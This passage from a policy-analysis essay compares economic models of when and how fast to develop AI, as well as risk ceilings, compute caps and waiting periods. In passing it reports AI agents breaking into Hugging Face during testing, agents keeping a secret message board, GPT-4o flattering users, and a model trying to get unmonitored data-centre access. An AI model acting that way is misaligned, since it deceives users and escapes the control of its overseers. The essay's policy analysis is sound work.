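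The model's weak point is its assumption that μ falls at the same speed whether everyone uses the technology or nobody does. Forty years without AI in hospitals would teach people very little about its effects there. Acemoglu and Lensman say they made this assumption for simplicity and that early use might help people learn. The long delays also depend on their guess that a disaster would take 20 years to appear.

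Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, makes the opposite assumption, that society can learn whether AI is harmful only by using it. In the first of two periods, society chooses what share of possible uses to allow. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out before the second period equals that share.

Take a benefit of 1 from full use in each period, damage of 4 if AI is harmful, and a discount factor of 0.95. Without any learning, society should use AI only if the chance of harm, μ, is below 25 percent. If people can withdraw AI once they discover harm, full use in the first period has an expected value of

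1 − 4μ + 0.95(1 − μ),

which is positive up to about 39 percent. Between 25 and 39 percent, society should accept an expected loss at first in order to learn. (The January 2024 manuscript prints the general threshold with a sign error, so this figure comes from its payoff equation.)

If people cannot withdraw AI, they should be more careful. They should start with about two-thirds of full use at a 20 percent chance of harm, and just under half at 26 percent. At 26 percent, they would not use AI at all if they had no prospect of learning. The table shows how the general pattern compares with a world where nobody can learn.

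| How people discover harm | If they can withdraw AI | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| By using it | Use more at first | Use less if it looks worthwhile, more if it does not |
| By studying it in a lab | No change | Use less if it looks worthwhile, otherwise no change |

Gans is mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks. The model fits these fairly well, because limited use does limited damage and everyone is still there to respond. It does not fit a danger that could destroy everything the first time it appears, as in the second version of the trial above. In a newspaper-style article, *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, while it is still possible to limit the damage. This is good advice for harms that can happen on a small scale.

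*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that can raise the scale of its technology but never lower it. Information arrives both as the scale rises and as time passes. The firm wants to scale up more than society does, because it bears less of the harm or gets more of the gain. It may also know things the regulator does not.

Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an *adaptive speed limit*. The regulator works out how far it would scale the technology by each date if it were in charge, using only its own information, and forbids the firm to go further. It adjusts the limit as it learns. They prove that no other rule gives a better worst-case guarantee. If the firm has no extra information, the regulator cannot do better than its own best plan. A firm that knows more will sometimes choose to go slower than the limit. Because the firm is more eager to scale than society is, any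 information that makes it slow down would make society want to slow down too, so the firm's private knowledge can only help.

They also prove that, with a finite number of technology levels, this is the only rule that gives the same guarantee and that the regulator would never have reason to replace later. The result still holds if waiting gives people time to make the technology safer. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) had already found that limits that tighten or loosen with the regulator's beliefs give the best guarantee against whatever firms might privately know.

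This is an elegant argument for giving a regulator a simple tool, but it contains no estimate of how high the speed limit should be. The regulator still has to solve its own stopping problem to set it. A rule with the best worst case may do worse on average than one that lets a well-informed firm go faster. The model also has only one firm, so it leaves out the possibility that slowing down hands the lead to a rival.

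### How much risk is growth worth?

Stanford economist Charles Jones leaves learning out of his model in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In the simplest version, people choose how many years to run AI before switching it off for good. They know that AI makes consumption grow 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone.

Each extra year before stopping brings more consumption but risks everything people already have. As people get richer, they have more to lose, and further consumption adds less to their lives. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the growth rate is ten times the risk. Jones assumes that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption at the start. The time it takes to rise from six to ten depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Each doubling of consumption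 improves life by the same amount if γ is 1, and by less than the previous doubling if γ is higher.

| γ | Years to run AI | Total risk of extinction | Consumption at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 33% | 55 times as high |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4% | 1.6 times |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2% | 1.3 times |

People who agree completely about the growth and the danger can therefore disagree about whether to accept a one-in-three chance of extinction, because they choose different values for a number on which economists have no firm consensus. The figures are useful for showing this, but they are a poor guide to when to stop a real AI programme, because the model assumes that the risk is known and constant, that it disappears when people switch AI off, and that nobody does safety research. A real developer faces a risk that is unknown and probably rises as its AI systems improve.

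### Moving fast and pausing late

Jones also found that people should accept much more risk if AI would help them live longer, because extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes this idea much further and compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will die without some medical breakthrough.

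The simplest calculation gives people an average of 40 more years without superintelligence. With it, they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live about 1,400 more years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching gives a longer expected life whenever

(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40,

or as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

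People can also wait for safety research to reduce the risk. Let d₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1 in 40), d₁ the rate afterwards (1 in 1,400), and k the rate at which research reduces the risk. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(d₀ − d₁)/(d₀ + k).

Until then, another year of research saves more expected life than people lose by waiting. The table shows Bostrom's results for this version of the model.

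| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Delays are longest when research moves at an intermediate speed. Very fast research is soon complete, so the delay is short, while very slow research makes waiting pointless unless the risk is extreme.

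Bostrom then lets the speed of safety research change. Once AGI exists, researchers can study the real system and use it to help them, so progress should be fast at first and slow down later. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and the risk falls 5 percent a year until then. It then falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, 25 percent for the next year, and 5 percent for five years after that. If the risk today is 20 percent, the best pause once AGI exists is about nine months. If it is 50 percent, the best pause is 1.3 years. (These figures also assume a 3 percent discount rate, better lives after launch, and some aversion to risk.)

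If developers could speed up the first stage as well, the best plan at a 20 percent risk would be to skip the five years, pause for 1.3 years, and launch 3.7 years ahead of schedule. Bostrom uses the phrase "swift to harbor, slow to berth" for this approach of developing quickly and then pausing before launch.

In another version of Bostrom's model, nobody knows the initial risk, and developers use tests to decide when to launch instead of fixing a date in advance. A system with a 20 percent chance of causing catastrophe, for example, fails each test with a probability of 20 percent. Developers launch sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. Adjusting the date this way always improves the expected outcome, but by less than 4 percent in Bostrom's scenarios, because the tests are infrequent and weak.

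Bostrom does not treat these results as a case against every pause, but he lists many ways a pause could go wrong. A pause that comes too early may seem pointless and make people unwilling to pause again when it would help. An exemption for national security could push AI work into the military. A temporary pause might also become permanent, since each time the launch date arrived, people could find it easier to postpone it again.

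The case for pausing late depends on how dangerous an AGI is before it is launched. Bostrom considers the possibility that near-AGI systems will make the world more dangerous, and finds that doubling the death rate shortens the best pause. But in his main model, an AGI adds no danger of its own while developers are still studying it. This assumption looks optimistic, because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing. If a system can escape or sabotage the research while people study it, part of the risk comes before the pause begins.

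The result also assumes that people have no other way to live much longer. If a medical advance lowered death rates to the post-launch level by the time AGI arrived, the best pause in the scenario above would rise from 1.3 years to 6.3 years at an initial risk of 50 percent. Bostrom thinks such an advance is more plausible if AGI takes several decades to arrive.

Critics mostly objected to the ethics. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, points out that the calculation gives no weight to future generations and measures people's well-being rather than their preferences. He suspects most people would refuse even a small chance of human extinction in exchange for living to 1,000. He would want the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launched superintelligence. This last objection is hard to answer with the surgery comparison, because patients can normally refuse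 an operation.

In the LessWrong forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse considering only existing people as an overall view, though it might be part of a better one. He also argued that analyzing the trade-offs can help whoever makes the decision. Both replies are reasonable, but the critic was right that some of the paper's conclusions, including the surgery comparison, appear without the qualification about considering only existing people.

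### Why the models disagree

Acemoglu and Lensman favour slow adoption and Gans often favours fast adoption, largely because they disagree about how people discover harm. Experience with AI supports each view for different dangers. OpenAI noticed GPT-4o's flattery only after releasing the new version to the public, which fits Gans's model. The agents' secret message board appeared during OpenAI's own tests, so finding it required building capable agents but not selling them. Other work, such as a long laboratory trial on biological weapons, can continue while a developer holds back its next model. A developer can therefore have good reason to build and study a model but no good reason to release it widely just to see what happens.

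The other large disagreement is about what people lose by waiting. Bostrom's death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5 percent a year, gives the right average lifespan but greatly overstates how many people die during a short delay. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 0.76 percent of the world's population a year. Most people now alive are not old, so most of the deaths in his calculation should come decades later.

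Someone who cares mainly about the survival of civilisation would use an even lower figure, such as Carlsmith's rough 0.1 percent a year for existential catastrophes from other causes. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder 2021) compares the same two dangers and finds that accepting a risk of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity. Selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher risk.

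The next table uses Bostrom's simplest timing model, without discounting, and starts from a 20 percent risk. Only the yearly loss from waiting and the speed of safety research vary. For civilisation, the table assumes that a successful launch removes the other existential dangers.

| Yearly loss from waiting | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (Bostrom's death rate) | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years |
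| 0.76% (today's actual death rate) | No delay | 11 years | 4.3 years |
| 0.1% (other existential catastrophes) | 79 years | 29 years | 7.1 years |

Correcting the death rate alone lengthens the delay from 8 months to 11 years. The correction is smaller in Bostrom's versions with discounting, where people also lose by having to wait for a better life. The longest delays in the table are less believable because they assume that research would keep reducing the risk at the same rate for decades.

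The moral disagreement matters much less if safety research is fast. When the risk falls by half each year, the optimal pause ranges from under three years to about seven, so people with very different values could agree on a pause of two or three years. When it falls by only 1 percent a year, the range runs from no pause to most of a century. Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

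## Speed limits and risk ceilings instead of triggered pauses

Under an if-then commitment, a developer can advance at any speed until a test result triggers a pause. A *speed limit* instead caps the rate of progress throughout, and a *risk ceiling* caps the estimated chance of catastrophe in each month or year. Neither rule requires knowing in advance how capable models must be to become dangerous. Koh and Sanguanmoo's theory gave a reason for a speed limit that a regulator adjusts as it learns, but it did not include a figure. Several people proposed figures in the second half of 2026.

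### Pauses, compute shares and lags

Shortly after the employees' open letter of July 2026, the AI Futures Project published four tentative options for regulating US companies, with numbers meant as examples. It proposed that the government start with the simplest option and move on to those that work better but are harder to run.

The simplest option is a temporary pause, under which frontier companies spend all their compute on serving outside customers or leave it idle. An inspector only has to check that the chips are doing nothing else. A company could cheat by having a friendly customer use its model to generate training data and then buying that data. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' conversations.

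Another option lets training resume on a small scale. Companies would spend at least 70 percent of their compute on customers and 25 percent on published safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Inspectors would have to know what each job is for, which is difficult because a lot of research improves both safety and capability. The duty to publish helps because a company that used its safety share to make its models more capable would pay for the compute and then have to give the results to its competitors. But a company that had to publish everything might keep its best code out of its safety experiments, which would make them less useful. The AI Futures Project would start with a safety share of about 5 percent, let auditors approve some redactions, and raise the share once the arrangement worked.

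A fixed share also gets weaker as the company grows. If compute triples every year, as in Anthropic's illustration of a normal year, then in less than three years 5 percent of the company's compute will equal all the compute it has today. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) suggests a cap that avoids this, such as 10 percent of what companies were spending on compute at the end of 2026.

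*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, November 2026) worked out the inspection in more detail. A company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it and for how long, and sort the jobs by whether they improve capabilities. It would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. The company would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had counted as not improving capabilities.

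Larsen and Dean use a cap of 15 percent of a company's compute for capabilities research, compared with 64 percent in their example of a company without a cap. They worry most about companies using somebody else's compute or labelling capabilities research as something else. They think the basic method would fail against companies trying to evade it, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all the company's compute, a company that reported 15 percent might really be using 21 percent, which is well over the cap but still about a third of the uncapped figure.

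The remaining way to slow research directly is to impose a lag, for example by allowing only models at least nine months old to help with AI research. To enforce this, an inspector would have to see enough of what newer models are doing to tell whether any of it counts as AI research. Exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety work would be useful, but a company could hide capabilities research under each of them. The rule would also have to forbid a company from using its newest model to teach an older, permitted one, and forbid its researchers from putting questions to the public version of the new model on their own phones.

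A lag has a larger effect when progress is faster. The table shows how far the best permitted model would trail the newest one in effective compute, at the two growth rates from Anthropic's illustration. It assumes smooth progress and ignores the slowdown that the lag would cause.

| Lag | Ninefold growth a year | 81-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.09× | 1.18× |
| 60 days | 1.4× | 2.1× |
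| 90 days | 1.7× | 3.0× |
| 6 months | 3× | 9× |
| 9 months | 5.2× | 27× |

People who doubt that AI will speed up AI research can accept a lag more easily, because if they are right, companies will lose little by waiting. In August the AI Futures Project recommended choosing either compute shares or a lag. By November, *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026) favoured using both if politics allowed, since a compute cap slows research immediately and a lag does more in the long run.

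### Where 1 percent a month comes from

The last of the four options is a risk ceiling. Several outside organisations would have the same access to a company as its employees. Each would estimate the chance that the company's work over some future period would lead to an irreversible AI takeover, and the weighted average of their estimates would have to stay below a limit, for example 1 percent a month. A company above the limit could slow down or become safer at the same speed. It might switch to methods that are ten times less efficient but easier to control, or stop using a model it had caught misbehaving.

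The AI Futures Project bases the 1 percent on these assumptions:

1. At full speed, it takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outdoes the best human experts at nearly all mental work.
2. Those 18 months carry a 75 percent chance of takeover.
3. Regulation could lower this to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China.
4. Three companies are at the frontier.

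Three companies working for 18 months make 54 company-months. If each company runs a risk r every month, and the risks are independent, the total risk is

1 − (1 − r)⁵⁴.

This equals 40 percent when r is 0.94 percent. The same formula gives 2.5 percent a month at full speed, so the ceiling would require each company to cut its monthly risk by about 60 percent.

But the dangerous period lasts 18 months only at full speed, and companies would probably meet the ceiling partly by slowing down. If that added a year, three companies at the ceiling would run a total risk of 60 percent over 90 company-months. To keep the total at 40 percent, the regulator would have to lower the ceiling to 0.57 percent. A monthly ceiling limits how fast risk builds up, so a regulator that cares about the total also needs a budget for the whole period. The AI Futures Project does treat 1 percent as an average, and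 would set the maximum higher because the early months may be safer than the later ones.

The project itself calls the figure "enormously high". The FAA allows aircraft a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. One percent a month is about one in 73,000 per hour, roughly 14,000 times the FAA's limit, and the outcome would be far worse than a plane crash. Even so, the project thinks companies might find the ceiling extremely difficult to meet.

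An inspector enforcing a risk ceiling has to observe nearly everything and also predict how the company will respond if its next training run produces a more capable model than it expected, or if it catches a model trying to get unmonitored access to a data centre. The inspector also has to predict whether the managers will follow their written plan.

A company can get around a risk ceiling without hiding anything, by influencing the assessors. Nobody can check their estimates against a record of past catastrophes, and experts disagree widely. Suppose three equally weighted assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.1, 1 and 10 percent. The average is 3.7 percent, so the company has to change something. If it gets the most worried assessor replaced by someone who agrees with either of the others, it passes. Governments could also abuse the system by appointing assessors who are harsh on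 a company they dislike. That would be harder with compute shares, which are the same for everyone.

In August, the AI Futures Project called a well-run risk ceiling its best guess at the ideal rule. In late November, Westover argued on the project's blog against a similar rule, in which auditors halt a company whose safety case does not convince them. Nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so Westover expects confusing arguments, heavy pressure to approve, and companies that continue dangerously with official approval. A driver who knows exactly where a cliff edge is should still brake early, because the brakes may be weaker than expected. Westover would start now with a cruder rule, such as a six-month lag.

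This criticism of the estimates is convincing. A six-month lag also rests on a guess about how much slowing is enough, but an inspector can check whether a company obeys it.

### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wants a lag, though a much shorter one. In his September essay, he proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, and that companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

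*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, turned this into an outline for a law. The law would require risk assessments, independent testing, evaluators inside the companies, and a speed limit on AI that improves AI. According to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), it would also keep triggers, in the form of capability thresholds that block the training or deployment of models whose safety and security have not improved to match. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a further passage saying that a company that obeyed the law should still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness.

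The speed limit is a waiting period, "set at perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", before a significantly more capable frontier model may help improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen it substantially. Amodei thinks it would be dangerous for any company to let AI models build their own successors without human intervention and understanding, which he says may soon be possible. The waiting period is meant to set a limit well before that point. But because it applies only to "significantly" more capable models, a company could avoid it by improving its model in many steps that are each too small to count as significant.

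Anthropic did not adopt the 60 days itself. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making future models more capable. The model can still do safety and security work during that time. This exception is sensible, but somebody has to decide which research counts as safety or security work.

Anthropic also postponed *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the company moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and will extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Amodei said that no safety incident lay behind the decision. Anthropic used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and it found and fixed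 more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. (Without knowing how serious they were, it is hard to say whether this number is reassuring.)

The pretraining delay resembles a conditional pause more than a speed limit, since it ends when Anthropic is satisfied with its progress. But Anthropic judges that progress itself, and its other research can continue during the delay.

### Is 14 days far too little?

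Olle Häggström, who had also objected to Bostrom's case for launching superintelligence, was almost speechless at the 14 days. After the September essay, he had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing down to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) now thinks that 85 would have been more accurate, and that the driver needs to stop.

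He supposes that six more generations of models would take Anthropic to the point where it could no longer stop its AI. Six waits of 14 days would then add up to 84 days. This assumes no progress during the waits, which favors Anthropic because research continues with the previous model. For that reason, the simulation in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) gives a delay of only 37 days for a 14-day wait.

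The proposed law does better by the same arithmetic. Six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to 12 to 18 months, about the "extra year or two" that Amodei had said could greatly reduce the danger. But again, the delay is that long only if research stops during every wait, and the title of Gould and Bostock's post gives their estimate of what happens when research continues. By the standard of Amodei's September essay, even the longer waiting period is therefore too short unless the agency extends it or other rules also slow research.

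Häggström also objects that Anthropic will adopt the longer wait only if its competitors have to do the same. He thinks anyone who is on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay it. The Straits Times sees the gap between 14 and 60 days as a sign of the pressure on Anthropic from investors and rivals. Amodei answers that even a short delay keeps a new model from starting work on its successor immediately, and that Anthropic may lengthen the delay. By experimenting with a short wait, a company can learn how to tell forbidden research from permitted research, but it gains very little time.

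Amodei rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that companies can build it safely. He thinks the right choices can make the risk very small.

As the bad-news principle implies, the benefits are a weak argument against a short stop. The worry about authoritarian states is a stronger argument, but it depends on how far behind they are. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) proposes that US companies pause AI research now to show China that they are serious, negotiate an international slowdown, and resume as slowly as possible if the talks fail. Lifland doubts that anyone will learn how to align superintelligence with high confidence in a year or two.

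That leaves the belief that companies can build AI safely. Amodei adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is an if-then commitment without a trigger, and it would be much more useful if Anthropic wrote down what evidence would change its mind.

### Thresholds that start a slowdown

Speed limits also need a starting date. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should begin by the time companies would rather lose all their human programmers than lose their AI. Its members' median forecasts of when that will happen range from 2027 to 2030, and they disagree about whether starting immediately would be good.

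The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, builds the whole policy around such a starting point. It wants careful analysis to identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and at what level. If a company passed that level, the government would give it incentives to move compute and staff to serving customers and developing new applications, or to research that makes further automation safer. That research includes work on society's defences, for example against engineered viruses.

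IFP hopes that thresholds will help people with different expectations agree, which was also part of the appeal of if-then commitments. It says that paced progress could still be much faster than today's, as long as jumps like Claude Mythos's in cybersecurity did not happen every day.

For now, IFP recommends only preparation, such as a budget of at least $84 million a year for the US government's AI testing centre. It wants these policies to target serious and irreversible harms, be worthwhile even if the danger never appears, and avoid putting cautious companies at a disadvantage.

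These are good criteria, but the proposal leaves open the hardest part, which is what the thresholds should be. METR's wide estimate for Anthropic, from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, suggests that it will be difficult to measure whether a threshold has been crossed. A threshold that only starts a slowdown could reasonably take effect at the low end of such a range, because a false alarm would do less harm than under a rule that stops everything.

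### When nobody knows where danger begins

Suppose again that danger begins at an unknown point, equally likely to be anywhere in the next 12 doublings of effective compute. A trigger after 6 doublings has an even chance of firing too late. When it fires in time, the developer stops 3 doublings too early on average. Moving the trigger to 3 doublings cuts the chance of being late to one in four, but when it fires in time, the developer stops 4.5 doublings too early on average.

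A speed limit can give people time to react wherever the danger lies, though it does not stop the developer from reaching it. If the first signs of trouble appear one doubling before the danger, and people need four months to notice and respond, then progress must not exceed three doublings a year. At ninefold growth a year, one doubling takes 3.8 months, which is slightly too short. At 81-fold growth, it takes 1.9 months. To set the limit, a regulator has to know how much warning to expect and how quickly people respond. It can learn something about both from past incidents, but these also show that extra time can be wasted. For example, OpenAI had about six weeks between the first sign of trouble and the break-in at Hugging Face.

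Under a risk ceiling, uncertainty counts against the company, as a careful regulator would want. Assessors who cannot tell whether a model is dangerous should give a higher risk estimate, and the company then has to supply evidence or better safeguards. But if the assessors' estimates are five times too low, a ceiling of 1 percent a month allows an actual risk of 5 percent a month.

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that governments should prefer caps or taxes that they can tighten and loosen, because nobody can time a pause precisely. A pause that comes too early also keeps people from finding out where the danger is. This is good advice if governments can adjust the caps or taxes faster than AI changes and if the danger grows gradually. If a single step could cause the whole disaster, the developer has to refuse to take it, even after approaching it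 slowly.

*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) recommends using limits on compute, safety requirements and speed limits in sequence. Speed limits and triggers work better together. If a developer tests every four months and its effective compute grows 81-fold a year, it can reach 4.3 times the trigger level between tests, so it needs a safety buffer at least that large. With a limit of three doublings a year, it can reach at most twice the trigger level, and a twofold buffer is enough if the test catches the danger and the developer stops training during the test.

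## A numerical model of when to pause and for how long

A company may have to slow down a great deal to stay under a risk ceiling, and a rival could overtake it. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model to find out when a regulator can promise both a limit on risk and a limit on delay. Gan also worked out when a pause lowers total risk and when a later pause is better than an earlier one. The answers depend heavily on how much protection a month of safety research provides.

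### Danger from waiting and danger from advancing

*State hazard* is danger that accumulates with each month spent using a model of a given capability, because longer use gives the model more chances to act against its developer's intentions. *Step hazard* is danger that comes from each advance to a stronger model, however quickly the developer makes that advance. The distinction comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives asteroid strikes as an example of state hazard and the creation of the first superintelligence as an example of step hazard.

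Hazards add up over time, and a total hazard of H means a 1 − e^(−H) chance of catastrophe. Suppose a developer builds three models in turn and keeps each for four months. Each month carries a state hazard of 0.01, and each advance carries a step hazard of 0.05. The total is 0.12 + 0.15 = 0.27, or a 24 percent chance of catastrophe. If the developer keeps each model for eight months instead, the total state hazard doubles to 0.24, the total step hazard stays at 0.15, and the chance rises to 32 percent. Going more slowly increases the chance of catastrophe unless the developer uses the extra time to make the models safer.

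### A company that divides its compute

In Gan's model, a company divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed, the shares are 45, 50 and 5 percent. Total compute doubles every six months. Capability research produces stronger models, which speed up further capability research.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which lowers the hazard of every later model:

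hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × pace of progress) × e^(−S).

Each increase of 0.69 in S halves the hazard. Extra compute helps safety research less and less, so if the company moved all its compute into safety research, it would use 20 times as much there as before but learn only 2.7 times as fast.

The most important inputs are unmeasured judgments that Gan took from the AI Futures Project. The model and the project's risk ceiling both cover the period from automated coding to AI that outdoes the best experts, and both assume that at full speed this period would last 18 months and carry a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The model also assumes that the leading country has a 12-month lead, meaning that its closest rival would need a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

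Gan then chose a productivity for safety research that would make a one-year pause at the start cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent, the project's figure for regulated development. At that productivity, a month of safety research at the usual 5 percent share removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Because the effect of a one-year pause is assumed, the model can't confirm it and can only show what else would follow from it.

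Gan also assumed that the danger grows steeply with capability. Because progress speeds up too, three-quarters of the total hazard falls in the last three months.

### The pause test

Let A be the total hazard still ahead, w the hazard of keeping the current model for another month, and g the monthly rate at which safety research reduces later hazard. A short pause removes gA of later hazard for each month it lasts, and adds w while the company waits. It lowers the total risk if

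gA > w.

At the start of the 18 months, A is 1.386, which corresponds to the 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The first model is fairly safe, so w is only 0.00235. With the usual share of compute in safety research, g is 0.086, so a pause removes about fifty times as much hazard as it adds.

A longer pause passes the test under the same condition if the company afterwards follows the path it would have taken anyway. If it pauses for a year and moves its capability-research compute into safety, it learns 2.16 times as fast as usual. The later hazard falls from 1.386 to 0.149 and waiting adds 0.011, so the chance of catastrophe drops from 75 to 15 percent.

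A pause becomes less useful as the models get stronger, because keeping the current model becomes more dangerous and less hazard remains for new knowledge to remove. With the usual safety share, a pause stops helping if it starts after month 15.9. If the company moves its capability-research compute into safety, a pause can start as late as month 16.7 and still help. If it gives all its compute to customers, it learns half as fast as usual, and the latest useful start is month 14.8.

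Binder's 2021 model of when to launch a superintelligence has a similar test. People should wait while the chance of a safe launch is growing faster, in proportion, than the rate at which other dangers could destroy humanity. If b is the yearly hazard from those other dangers and safety research cuts the launch risk at a rate k, they should wait until the launch risk has fallen to

b/(b + k).

With b at 0.1 percent and k at 10 percent, the launch threshold is about 1 percent. A government that feared for its own survival and put b at 1 percent would launch at 9 percent.

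Binder worried that spreading a safety technique could therefore increase the risk to humanity by making a launch acceptable to such a government while it was still too dangerous for everyone else. This could happen if others would have used the extra time to stop the government or make the launch safer. Otherwise, the government would have launched anyway once the risk reached 9 percent, and the technique would have done no harm.

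The two models differ mainly in where the danger of waiting comes from. In Binder's, it comes from the rest of the world and is the same every year, while in Gan's it comes from the AI the company already has, so waiting with a weak AI is much safer than waiting with a strong one.

### Learning first or developing first

Shah, Amodei and Bostrom all argued that researchers learn more from stronger models. Gan tests how much this matters by letting safety research become three times as productive over the 18 months. Lessons from weak models may also not apply to strong ones, which is a second reason to wait. Gan represents this by letting half of the safety knowledge lose its value between the first model and the last.

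The table shows the results for a 12-month pause in which the company moves its capability-research compute into safety. It then returns to its original pace of progress and its usual safety share.

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Knowledge that keeps its value | Best month to start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk at the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
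| Three times as high | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

A later pause is noticeably better only when both reasons apply, and even then by just 3 percentage points, or about 6 if the whole period takes 36 months instead of 18. A company that cannot tell which row describes its situation should pause early, because it would lose little if that choice were wrong.

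But "early" here means as soon as AI can fully automate coding. The results don't show whether a pause in 2023 would have been better, and they are compatible with Bostrom's advice to develop quickly and then pause before launch. They are evidence against waiting until the last few months, when Gan assumes that the model under study is already very dangerous.

### Promising a ceiling and a deadline

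Gan's main question is whether a regulator can guarantee both a risk ceiling and a deadline. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. The deadline requires each level of capability to arrive no more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, so that the rival cannot overtake.

A short calculation gives the minimum that any plan needs:

1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling.
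2. Reducing it to the ceiling takes 5.8 halvings.
3. With all compute in safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the whole reduction takes 17.2 months.
4. The deadline allows 30 months, which is 18 at full speed plus the 12-month lead.

If safety research is less than 0.57 times (17.2/30) as productive as Gan assumed, no plan can stay within both the ceiling and the limit on delay. A regulator who thinks it might be only half as productive would have to accept a higher ceiling or a longer delay.

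This calculation is optimistic because it assumes all compute goes to safety research and none to building the stronger models. Gan therefore also describes a plan that would work, in which the company spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research. By then it has four times as much compute, so it can develop models at the original pace with 12.5 percent of its compute instead of 50. It puts the rest into safety research until the end.

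This plan works if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. At that productivity, it leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results do not show whether any plan would work.

The plan loses 13 percent of the value of the company's services over five years, but customers would get nothing for the first 30 months. Few companies could survive that long without customers unless somebody else paid for the compute. The loss is only 13 percent because compute and capability grow so fast that five years of services are worth nearly 14 times as much as the first two years. If the period from automated coding to the final model took 36 months at full speed, the five-year loss would be 43 percent.

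Better evidence about safety research would greatly reduce the value lost by keeping the promises. If the regulator could rule out productivity below the assumed figure, the company could spend 7.5 months on safety research alone, then give 39 percent of its compute to customers while developing stronger models. This plan would lose 4.1 percent of the five-year value, though still about half of the value of the first two years. The remaining risk would again be 8 percent.

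Many people think 75 percent is far too high for the risk at full speed. Gan cites a forecasting group's estimate of 25 percent for an AI takeover by 2100, and surveys in which AI researchers gave medians of 5 to 10 percent. Lower figures leave 0.57 and 0.69 unchanged only because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion. If the risk at full speed were 10 percent and the ceiling stayed at 0.0492, the same arithmetic would give a minimum productivity of about 0.21.

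The ceiling alone also guarantees little safety. A hazard of 0.0492 in each of 30 months gives a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. The plan's risk is much lower because its hazard is far below the ceiling for most of that time.

### Which start dates keep both promises

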